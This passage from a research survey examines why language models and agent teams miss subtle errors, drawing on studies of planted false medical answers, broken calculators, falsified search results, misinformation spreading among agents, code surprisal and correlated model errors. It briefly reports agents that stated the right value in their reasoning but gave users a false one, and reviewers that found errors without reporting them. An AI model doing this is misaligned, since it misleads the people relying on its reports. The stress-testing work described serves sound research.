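4. If the answer fools none of the three models or fails the meaning check, the Qwen model tries again with feedback. If it keeps failing, the researchers keep the attempt most similar to the true answer.

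An answer that fooled all three models was "hard", one that fooled two was "medium", and one that fooled only one was "easy". Answers kept after repeated failures also went into the easy group.

The meaning check uses two-way entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The patient has type 1 diabetes" entails "the patient has diabetes", but not the other way round, so the two statements differ in meaning. Statements that entail each other mean the same thing. A language model scores the entailment in each direction from 0 to 1, and the lower score counts:

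two-way entailment = the lower of (A entails B, B entails A)

Pandit and colleagues rejected a false answer if this score reached 0.75. This check shows that the two answers differ, but not that the second is false. One of their examples of an incomplete answer, "Penicillin kills bacteria" in reply to a question about how penicillin treats strep throat, is true but leaves a lot out. Incomplete answers were also the hardest type to catch. Qwen 2.5 7B judged 54% of them correctly, compared with 76.6% of the few answers with invented evidence. The models' instructions listed incomplete answers as errors, but a reviewer that accepted one may have missed an omission rather than a falsehood.

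In the main test, models saw one answer at a time and decided whether it was false. Their score, F1, combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The table gives the F1 scores of six of the 14 models, with and without the passage from the abstract:

| Model | Helped sort the answers | Easy | Hard | Easy, with passage | Hard, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
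| GPT-4o | No | 0.844 | 0.625 | 0.947 | 0.811 |
| GPT-4o mini | Yes | 0.783 | 0.446 | 0.914 | 0.761 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Yes | 0.693 | 0.347 | 0.918 | 0.758 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.733 | 0.402 | 0.923 | 0.770 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 0.679 | 0.372 | 0.880 | 0.722 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | No | 0.667 | 0.556 | 0.693 | 0.661 |

All 14 models did worse on hard answers than on easy ones. But F1 can mislead, because if half of the answers are true, a checker that calls every answer false has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67. GPT-4o is far more useful than such a checker, yet it scored below 0.67 on hard answers without the passage. The small 3B Qwen model seems to have flagged nearly everything. With the passage, its overall precision of 0.514 and F1 of 0.676 imply that it flagged about 99% of the false answers and most of the true ones.

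### The circularity problem

Three of the 14 models had also sorted the answers, and an answer counted as hard only if they had already missed its error. Their low scores on the hard answers are therefore partly a result of the sorting, and it would be circular to explain those scores by saying that the errors were subtle.

Luck also affects the labels. If all the false answers were equally convincing and the three models were guessing, each answer would have a ½ × ½ × ½ chance of fooling all three, so one in eight would be labelled hard despite being no more convincing than the rest.

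Models that took no part in the sorting provide a better test of the labels. On average, the three sorting models scored 0.34 lower on hard answers than on easy ones, and the other eleven scored 0.20 lower. The labels therefore predict what other models will miss, but less strongly. Some of the eleven are closely related to the sorting models, which could make them vulnerable to the same falsehoods. Llama 3.1 8B is not closely related to them, and its score still dropped by 0.31. On the other hand, a few of the eleven had small drops because they were poor at telling true answers from false ones at any level.

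### Closeness to the true answer

Pandit and colleagues also tried to find out what made some of the false answers more convincing than others. They generated 50 false answers per question and used two-way entailment to group those with the same meaning. The answers in a group tended to either all fool the checking models or all fail to, which suggests that content mattered more than wording.

They then compared the groups with the true answer using three measures. Two use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The third counts shared words.

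| Measure | Groups that fooled models | Groups that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of embeddings (higher is closer) | 0.715 | 0.696 |
| Distance between embeddings (lower is closer) | 0.714 | 0.750 |
| Shared words, ROUGE-1 (higher is closer) | 0.358 | 0.319 |

The convincing groups were closer to the truth on all three measures, but the differences were too small to help much in predicting whether a particular answer fools a model.

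One question was whether well-differentiated liver cancer is clinically an early cancer. According to the study, it is not. False answers fooled the models when they said the cancer is early because it is not aggressive, but not when they cited its "high histological grade". Doctors consider well-differentiated tumours low-grade, so the second reason contradicts the question, which is a clue that the answer is wrong.

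A hard wrong answer can also be the opposite of the truth. Another question asked whether sight loss from amblyopia, or lazy eye, is permanent. The study found that older people who lost sight in their good eye could regain some in the weak one. The false answer was that the loss is permanent unless treated in childhood. This contradicts the study but matches traditional medical teaching, which probably appears many times in a model's training data.

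### Supplying the source and allowing "not sure"

Giving models the passage from the abstract helped more with hard answers than with easy ones. For nine general-purpose models, not including GPT-4o, the average F1 on hard answers rose from 0.412 to 0.716. Four models trained on medical text improved less, from 0.449 to 0.620. With the passage, models could compare an answer with its source instead of recalling medical facts, so much of the difficulty came from missing information.

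The researchers also let models answer "not sure". GPT-4o's overall F1 rose from 0.737 to 0.795, but it gave a verdict on only 33.9% of the answers. The 14B Qwen model's F1 rose from 0.619 to 0.762, and it judged 27.9%. The higher scores seem to cover only the answers the models judged, so most answers went unchecked. GPT-4o mini almost never used the option, and its precision fell from 77.2% to 66.8%.

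When it had the passage, GPT-4o gave a verdict on 95.2% of the answers. A "not sure" response may therefore be most useful as a sign that the reviewer needs the source.

### A calculator that returns wrong numbers

In arithmetic it is easier to say exactly how wrong an answer is. Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, gave five models 300 short problems along with the output of a broken calculator, which showed no error message. If the correct result was 25, the calculator might return:

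- 21, with one digit changed
- 205, with the magnitude shifted
- −25, with the sign reversed

People can often reject such results without working out the answer. The researchers' example is 120 × 131, which is 15,720. These are some wrong results and the quickest way to expose each one:

| Wrong result | Check |
|---|---|
| −15,720 | Two positive numbers have a positive product |
| 157,200 | 120 × 130 is 15,600, so this is ten times too large |
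| 15,726 | A multiple of 120 must end in 0 |
| 15,730 | A multiple of 120 is a multiple of 3, so its digits must add up to one; these add up to 16 |
| 15,750 | Passes all four checks |

A rough estimate directly exposes only the second of these. Although 15,730 is closer to the right answer than 15,750, it fails a check that 15,750 passes. How hard a wrong number is to spot depends on both the size of the error and which checks the reviewer makes.

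The size of an error was a poor predictor of whether the models rejected it, and the number of changed characters was a better one. If the right answer is 123, then −123 is off by 246 but differs by one character, while 119 is off by only 4 but differs by two. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that models memorize strings instead of doing arithmetic.

That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 noticed reversed signs most often, even though a reversed sign changes only one character. GPT-3.5 and the smaller of two Command-R models noticed shifted magnitudes most often. All five models rejected far fewer wrong results when the right answer was above a million. They were also more likely to reject an error in a problem they could solve themselves.

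The researchers then tried three kinds of help. A disclaimer told the models that the tool could be wrong and asked them to verify its output. A second version added a confidence score, and a third listed things to check, such as the sign and the last digit. The table shows the percentage of problems the models solved with the broken calculator when asked to reason step by step:

| Model | No warning | Disclaimer | Confidence score | Checklist |
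|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46 | 81 | 79 | 80 |
| GPT-4 | 86 | 89 | 89 | 91 |
| Command-R | 29 | 42 | 44 | 47 |
| Command-R+ | 60 | 84 | 82 | 76 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93 | 95 | 95 | 90 |

The researchers calculated the confidence score from the number of characters that differed from the right answer, which made it an unusually good hint that a real calculator could not supply. Even so, it never changed the result by more than two points compared with the disclaimer alone.

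In a separate test, the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's output, which was correct half the time. Without a warning or step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 made the right choice 79% of the time. To score that high, it must have rejected at least 58% of the wrong outputs, even if it accepted every correct one. But when it had to solve the problems with the broken calculator, it got only 23% right, so it could often recognize an error that it failed to correct. Warnings made the smaller models reject many correct outputs as well.

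### Plausible and implausible tool results in newer agents

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, ran a similar test on 14 newer models with real web searches and a code interpreter. When an agent searched for the answer to a question, a program replaced the right answer in the search results with a false one. It also altered the numbers that the agent's code returned. The table shows how often the false value appeared in the agent's final answer:

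| Tool | False value | Adopted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Easily confused with the right answer | 68.0 |
| Search | Invented name or implausible number | 36.9 |
| Search | Answer to an unrelated question | 12.6 |
| Code | Altered by 1% to 100% | 35.5 |
| Code | Altered by 101% to 10,000% | 24.5 |

For a question about the German chancellor, the three false search answers were the former chancellor Olaf Scholz, an invented person called Teslan Fengrave, and "11". Agents adopted invented values like Fengrave almost three times as often as unrelated ones like "11", probably because an invented name at least fits the question. Scholz is more convincing because he was once the correct answer, and a model trained before he left office would have learned that he was chancellor.

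But agents also abandoned answers they could get right without a search. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey that flew into space earlier without reaching orbit.

Agents were only somewhat less likely to adopt the code's output when its error was much larger. Reversing the sign reduced adoption more. On problems the agents could solve without the tool, they adopted about half of the moderately altered results that kept the right sign. They adopted 33.5% of all moderately altered results on these problems, so they must have adopted roughly 17% of those with the wrong sign.

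Adoption rates varied widely between models. Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted 8.3% of the smaller errors in code and 0.7% of the larger ones, while GPT-5.4 nano adopted 60.4% and 54.7%. Adopting an error did not always mean missing it, since some agents stated the right value in their reasoning and then gave the user the false one.

Implausible results can also do harm. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that agents did worse with misleading tool results than with no evidence from the tool, whether the results were shuffled text or plausible distractors.

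### Claims graded before a team sees them

Researchers can avoid the circularity problem by grading falsehoods before testing anyone on them. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) graded 540 false claims and then tested them on teams of six agents. In each team, one agent promoted a claim, and the other five could accept it, reject it or remain uncertain. The agents exchanged messages, kept private notes and searched a simulated web, where the promoter and any agent that accepted the claim published articles.

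These are the average acceptance rates for four Qwen models, first when asked about the claim with no other information and then after ten rounds of discussion:

| Type of claim | Asked alone (%) | After discussion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, such as a pop group adding a member | 2.4 | 97.8 |
| Unusual but feasible | 1.3 | 96.0 |
| Implausible but coherent | 0.4 | 83.9 |
| Impossible, such as breaking a law of mathematics | 0.0 | 82.4 |

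The agents accepted claims more often the more plausible they were, but still accepted most of the impossible ones. The researchers' ranking didn't fit every model. Llama 3.1 8B accepted more of the impossible claims (57.9%) than of the merely implausible ones (52.4%). Grading the claims in advance avoids circularity, but the grades reflect what people find plausible, which may differ from what models tend to accept.

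A claim can become more convincing without changing. In one trial, an agent running on GPT-5.5 was at first uncertain about the Xiaomi Smart Band Rowan, a fitness band that does not exist, because only one article mentioned it. In the next round, a teammate accepted the claim and the agent's search returned three articles about the band, all written by other agents in the team. The agent then accepted the claim and published its own article. Overall, GPT-5.5 agents accepted 50.4% of the claims and Claude Opus 5 agents 39.9%.

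Fabricated evidence can also make a model much worse at recognizing some falsehoods than others, even if it recognized them at similar rates before. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5 recognized 99.6% of "easy" misinformation and 95.3% of "hard" misinformation before seeing fabricated evidence. After a first round of that evidence, it recognized 76.6% of the easy misinformation and 38.8% of the hard.

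### What each measure of subtlety captures

| Measure | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models fooled | Difficulty for those models | Why they were fooled, and whether others would be |
| Similarity in meaning to the true answer | Shared content | A single clue that gives the error away |
| Size of a numerical error | Distance from the right value | Whether a quick check exposes it |
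| Number of changed characters | How different the answer looks | Whether the change matters |
| Levels set in advance | Fit with people's expectations | What the model knows or has been shown |

The size of a number is especially hard to judge without context. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 wrong figures in financial analyses. Four models without access to the source documents caught 49% to 86% of dollar amounts that were off by 15% to 40%, and 71% to 98% of percentages that were off by 3 to 12 points. The researchers explain that a large company's costs could easily be 15% to 40% higher or lower. Moving a percentage by 3 to 12 points can be a much bigger change, for example from 4% growth to 14%.

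A figure can look wrong even when its size is plausible. Panda (2026), in *FinVerBench*, planted errors of 0.5% to 20% in company accounts, and one model found all of them. When the figures were rounded as in real accounts, it found 79%. The extra digits in the unrounded figures may have made some errors easier to detect, although rounding can also make a small discrepancy look normal. Nine of the 14 test runs flagged at least 95% of the correct accounts as containing errors, so their detection rates are weak evidence of which errors were subtle.

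An error can also become harder to detect as agents build on it. In Singh and Pawar's experiment, four agents in turn extracted the figures, analysed them, wrote a report and reviewed it. GPT-4o caught 72.0% of the wrong figures in the first agent's output and 50.9% in the last agent's. Some of that drop may be due to later agents leaving figures out. When the researchers ran the same chain on a different model, 60.7% of the wrong figures were still in the final report.

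## Why errors of meaning are harder to notice

Errors of meaning may be harder to notice for three main reasons. Broken syntax is rare in the text that models learn from, so it stands out, while a plausible mistake resembles correct work. Finding an error of meaning also takes outside information or extra work, but a parser can detect a missing colon without either. Finally, a reviewer may share the writer's misconception, especially if both run on the same model. Each explanation fits some of the evidence, but shared misconceptions probably account for few of the planted errors that reviewers miss.

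### Measuring surprise

Huang and colleagues favoured the first explanation for their six coding teams. A measure called surprisal makes it precise. A language model reads text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, a number or a punctuation mark, and gives each possible next token a probability. The surprisal of the token that actually appears is:

surprisal = −log₂(probability of the token)

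The unit is the bit. Each time the probability halves, the surprisal rises by one bit. These are illustrative numbers for the loop in `total`:

| Token | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Colon at the end of the line | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Line break where the colon should be | 0.001 | 10 |
| Loop starts at 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Loop starts at 1 | 0.125 | 3 |

Both errors are less likely than the correct text, but the missing colon stands out far more. Almost no working program has a line break where that colon should be, whereas many correct loops start at 1, for example to compare each price with the one before it.

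Researchers often average surprisal over all the tokens in a line, which makes a single odd token harder to see. The 2 extra bits from starting the loop at 1 instead of 0 would raise the average of a 12-token line by only 0.17 bits.

### Real bugs are only somewhat surprising

Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues tested this idea in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015), before large language models existed. They used a simple statistical model that predicts each token from the few before it. For every file in ten Java projects, they trained the model on the project's other files and measured the average surprisal of each line. They compared lines that programmers later changed in 8,296 bug fixes with lines that nobody had to fix.

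In fixes that removed at most two lines, the buggy lines averaged about 1.7 bits more surprising than the others. Including larger fixes reduced the difference to about 0.8 bits. The scores of the two groups overlapped a lot. If the scores follow bell curves, a random buggy line would be more surprising than a random ordinary line about 65% of the time for the small fixes and 57% for all fixes.

One bug looked normal because it repeated a line from elsewhere in the project. A programmer had copied the line and forgotten to change the name `maxChunkSize` to `maxHeaderSize`. The model assigned the copied line low surprisal, and correcting it raised the surprisal by 5.75 bits.

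Ray and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models assigned low probability to syntactically incorrect code, but they did not compare broken syntax with the bugs they studied. Those bugs came from code that programmers had already saved to a shared project, so most of it was presumably well formed.

Larger models give mixed results. Yang, Kolak and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair*, used three code models to rank the lines of faulty Java files by surprise. The models ranked the faulty line first for only 5, 9 and 38 of 395 real bugs. Surprise was more useful when combined with test results. A standard tool that uses tests to find suspicious lines ranked the faulty line first for 24 bugs, and reordering its top candidates by surprise raised this to 55.

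Using improbable tokens to locate errors worked much better on short functions. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) compared the probability of each token with that of the token the model considered most likely. In one example, the model gave the `==` in the code a probability of 1% and the alternative `!=` 95%. This method found the faulty line in about 82% of altered HumanEval problems and 53% of problems from a second collection.

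The 82% counts against the simplest version of the explanation. Writing `==` instead of `!=`, for example, is a semantic error, but it can be very surprising when the function is short and its purpose is clear. Semantic errors in HumanEval programs still did serious damage to the six coding teams.

Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, tested whether a model's familiarity with a bug makes it less surprising. They took 16,899 pairs of single-statement Java bugs and their fixes, and checked which versions were in a large public collection of training code. The table shows how often the model StarCoder2-7B favoured the fix, in percent, judging by the least likely token in each version or by an average over all its tokens:

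| Version in the training data | Least likely token | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Only the fix | 68 | 62 |
| Only the bug | 78 | 44 |
| Both | 73 | 51 |
| Neither | 76 | 57 |

The least likely token was a fairly good guide in every row. The average was little better than chance, and it favoured the bug when the model had seen only the bug.

Training data had an especially strong effect on whether a model favoured the fix over the bug when the two differed by a number, such as a loop that starts at 1 instead of 0. With another model, Mellum-4B, a score averaged over the tokens favoured the fix in 87 of 118 such pairs when only the fix was in the training data, but in 56 of 158 when only the bug was.

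When Al-Kaswan and colleagues had the models complete the code themselves, the models wrote the known bug more often than the known fix. In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) had found that an early OpenAI code model produced known bugs up to twice as often as known fixes. The bugs in these collections are mistakes that human programmers made and initially overlooked, so they may look unusually natural. But a model reviewing code is unlikely to find a line odd if it would have written the same line.

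### Why low probability does not lead to an objection

As a model reads a program, it calculates a probability for each token. It writes its review afterwards, and no built-in step turns a low probability into a review comment. The model has to learn that connection in training.

Objecting to everything improbable would also be a bad policy, because correct work often contains unusual names and new ideas. In one of Ray and colleagues' examples, a harmless logging line had high surprisal simply because nothing like it had appeared in the project before. Conversely, Yang and colleagues point out that a model may rank a subtly wrong program spread over several readable lines above a correct but dense one-line solution, because each token of the longer version is easier to predict.

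Experiments on grammar show that a model's answers about language can be only weakly connected to the probabilities it assigns to sentences. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) found that models generally did worse when asked about language than when measured by their probabilities. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. For each pair, they compared the probabilities the model gave the two sentences and separately asked it which was acceptable.

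Asking models directly and comparing the probabilities they assigned were both fairly accurate, but the two methods often failed on different sentences. Their agreement was about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model. Models with 70 billion parameters or more did better when asked, while smaller ones did better when their probabilities were compared. A large reviewer may therefore recognize some errors that a check based on surprisal would miss.

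A model's internal activity can also contain signs of an error that don't appear in its answer. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a simple classifier on a small Qwen model's internal activity as it solved mathematics problems. Given one correct and one wrong solution, the classifier identified the wrong one about 95% of the time. Comparing the probabilities of the written solutions identified it only 68% of the time. When asked how confident it was, the model rated its wrong solutions 4.55 out of 5 on average and its correct ones 4.87.

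Yuan and colleagues call this hidden error awareness, but the classifier may partly detect how hard a problem is. It was already right 79% of the time after the first step of a solution, before any mistake had appeared in the text. The classifier's scores still differed between right and wrong solutions to the same problem, moderately in three models and slightly in a fourth. The 95% figure is also the best result, and four other models scored between 72% and 85% on new problems.

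A model's internal activity may add little to what its outputs already reveal. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that adding the same kind of measure to information from the outputs improved error detection by 0.2 to 6 percentage points.

The same gap may explain why GPT-4o mini accepted the adviser's false pipe formula in one conversation and rejected it in another. The model likely assigned a low probability to the number 25 both times.

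### Missing information and missing work

A parser needs only the rules of the language, but finding an error of meaning requires something else to compare the work with. Each kind of check has its own gaps:

| Check | What it compares the work with | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | Rules of the language | A missing colon | A loop that starts at 1 |
| Running the program | What the computer can execute | An undefined name | A function that always returns 0 |
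| Test | The expected result for one input | The loop, using `[5, 2, 3]` | The loop, using `[0, 2, 3]` |
| Fresh calculation | The reviewer's own answer | A wrong total in a report | A mistake that the reviewer repeats |
| Retrieval | A source | A misquoted figure | A mistake in the source itself |

Errors of meaning are harder to find partly because of how they are defined. *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (2024) classifies a bug as functional only if the program has no syntax error and doesn't crash, so every functional bug has already passed the checks that ordinary software runs automatically.

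This would explain why Self-collaboration lost almost nothing to syntax errors, if it used a compiler. It also fits the cases where MAS-FIRE's teams recovered from wrong tool calls, at least when the tool returned an error.

Passing a check can also create false confidence. *Automatic Syntax Error Repair for Discrete Controller Synthesis using Large Language Model* (2025) describes a spelling checker that accepted "Level" because it is an ordinary English word, although the program required a different term and didn't compile. The model that repaired such errors sometimes changed what the program did, and in extreme cases it could remove whole blocks of logic. The program would then compile but no longer do its job, so the repair would have replaced a syntactic error with a semantic one.

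Tests leave many errors undetected. Yang and colleagues examined 1,290 automatically generated repairs that passed all of a project's tests, and only 197 were correct. The collection has exactly one correct repair for each bug, so the 85% that were wrong do not represent the usual failure rate, but they show that many different wrong programs can pass the same tests.

One of these bugs was in a charting library that crashed because it didn't check whether an object existed before using it. A repair tool's 19th attempt stopped the crash and passed every test, but didn't do what the developers intended. The language model rated this attempt as much less natural than the original line, and the correct repair as slightly more natural than that line. Ranking the repairs by this change in naturalness put the correct one first for 127 of the 197 bugs.

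More information helps reviewers too. In *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025), every model was better at locating bugs in real projects when given the bug report, which describes what went wrong. The gains from source passages in MedHallu and from retrieving cited papers in astrophysics fit this pattern.

Asking a model to recheck its work without giving it new information helps much less. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites earlier research that found self-correction unreliable without external feedback. When Yuan and colleagues asked two small Qwen models to retry every mathematics problem, the models' accuracy fell by three percentage points. Even when the researchers used the answer key to have the models retry only the problems they had gotten wrong, accuracy rose by just one point.

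Sometimes reviewers have all the information they need to find an error but don't do the necessary checking. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how well models found flaws in chains of reasoning. Missing steps were the hardest to detect, for people as well as models, because a reader has to notice something that isn't there. When asked generally to find errors, models caught 31% of them. When the prompt listed the types of error, they caught 79%, with the same 20% false-alarm rate on sound reasoning. With a prompt aimed specifically at missing steps, they caught 90%, but the false-alarm rate rose to 50%. The prompt's wording made little difference for contradictions and invented facts, which are visible in the text.

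Reviewers sometimes found an error but did not act on it. Graders described some errors without lowering the score, and ProReviewer logged some that it left out of its review. The need for information or work to find an error can't explain these cases.

### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

A fresh calculation helps only if the reviewer gets a different answer from the writer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong:

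| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

In the HuggingFace data, agreement between models was about 7 percentage points higher when they came from the same company and about 8 points higher when they had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

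The chance figures are calculated as if all the wrong options were equally likely to be chosen, which they rarely are. Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate the agreement between accurate models, because both would choose the right answer and be marked wrong. Even with these problems, a reviewer will still tend to approve the answer it would have given. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company.

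Adding more reviewers may not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found even stronger agreement on items selected because a cheaper scoring model had been most confidently wrong about them. Language-model judges given the same items repeated the error in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with an expected 50.3%.

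However, recent models don't all fail on the same items. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 check whether agents' work met a list of requirements. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks.

These results are compatible because they measure different things. The chance that a reviewer shares a writer's mistake has two parts:

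shared mistakes = share of the writer's mistakes where the reviewer is also wrong × share of those where both give the same wrong answer

If a reviewer also misses half of the questions the writer gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the writer on 60% of those (the rate Kim and colleagues measured), it shares 30% of the writer's mistakes. The overlap between the three newer models depends mainly on how often they are wrong on the same item, and a low overlap means one model can often catch another's errors. Most agent teams lose this advantage by using the same model for every role.

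*Verification Mirage* (2026) directly tested the effect of using the same model to answer and to review. Six models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged wrong answers from all six. The researchers hid who had written each answer and started a new conversation for each judgement. Models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even after the researchers adjusted for some models being more lenient and some errors being more convincing. A model with no record of having written an answer has no earlier position to defend, so the more likely explanation is that the same misconception affects both its answer and its judgement. Another possibility is that its own wording seems more natural to it.

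In most cases, though, shared misconceptions are a poor explanation for why a reviewer misses a planted error. When AutoInject changed a correct line of code, the team's own model had written the correct version, so it didn't hold the misconception, and teammates running on the same model probably didn't either. The explanation applies better to falsehoods that researchers choose because models tend to accept them, such as the hardest answers in MedHallu, and to mistakes that models make unprompted.

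### The same error in a model's own words

A model might also fail to correct its own mistake because it tends to continue what it has already written. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated this tendency from a lack of knowledge by testing the same error, such as the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, in two places. The model either replied to a user message containing the error or continued its own answer after the error had been placed at the start.

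Tsui tested 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. They received three sets of problems: 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with errors written by GPT-4.1, and 448 harder problems with genuine errors from other models. The table shows how often they reached the correct answer, in percent:

| Problems | Error in user's message | Error in model's answer | Error in model's answer, followed by "Wait" |
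|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| School mathematics | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

He summarized the difference in a measure called the blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

For the school mathematics problems, the average accuracies give a blind spot of 1 − (18.3 ÷ 88.1) = 79%. Averaged over the individual models and all three sets, the blind spot was 64.5%.

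Shared misconceptions can't explain this gap, because the same model often corrected the same error when it was in the user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap, although it gave the model no new facts. This supports the explanation that models tend to continue from errors in their own answers instead of revising them.

This need not mean that models favor their own work. They had not written the planted errors, and Tsui limits his conclusion to where an error appears in the conversation, not who wrote it. The two conditions also differ because a user's message calls for a reply, whereas a model that has just stated an answer may stop.

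Training data probably explains much of the effect. In five common training datasets, the typical answer contained no words such as "Wait" or "However" that often introduce a correction. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical answer contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Tsui trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these two, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems when the error was in its own answer rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, so the blind spot is probably a smaller problem for the leading models of late 2026 than for the models he tested.

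The blind spot doesn't explain why one agent misses another's mistake. A teammate's message normally reaches an agent as input, just as a user's message does, and the models usually corrected errors in the user's message. Tsui suggests that agent teams may partly avoid the blind spot for this reason. It is more relevant to a coder that keeps defending its first draft or a leader that has already adopted an adviser's formula.

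The result was different for mistakes that models had made unprompted. Tsui collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. In the rest, they may have lacked the knowledge or repeated the misconception, but the test doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Many of the problems were also very hard. Leaving out the competition mathematics raised the range for one of the two collections to 10.5–12.5%.

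Models have to solve the problem to succeed in this test, so they may have noticed some errors that they couldn't correct. This may partly explain the contrast with *Broken by Default*, in which models usually recognized the security flaws in their own code.

### The problem of missed misspellings

None of these explanations predicts that graders will overlook misspellings. A misspelling such as "tocixity" is a very improbable string, a reviewer can see that it is wrong without a source, and models are unlikely to share the belief that it is correct. Yet GPT-4-Turbo seldom lowered its score for misspellings when it had no reference answer.

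One possible reason is that models repair misspellings as they read. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) identified parts of several models that help recover the intended word, some using the neighbouring letters and others the wider context. If "tocixity" has much the same effect on later processing as "toxicity", a grader that concentrates on the content may not mention the misspelling.

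Graders may still notice the misspelling, however. In *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024), ChatGPT and Llama paid close attention to spelling mistakes when explaining their scores for students' essays. This, like GPT-4-Turbo's small deductions when it had a reference, suggests that many scores stayed the same because graders give spelling little weight. Researchers could test this by asking a grader to list every misspelling in an answer before scoring it, then comparing the list with the score.
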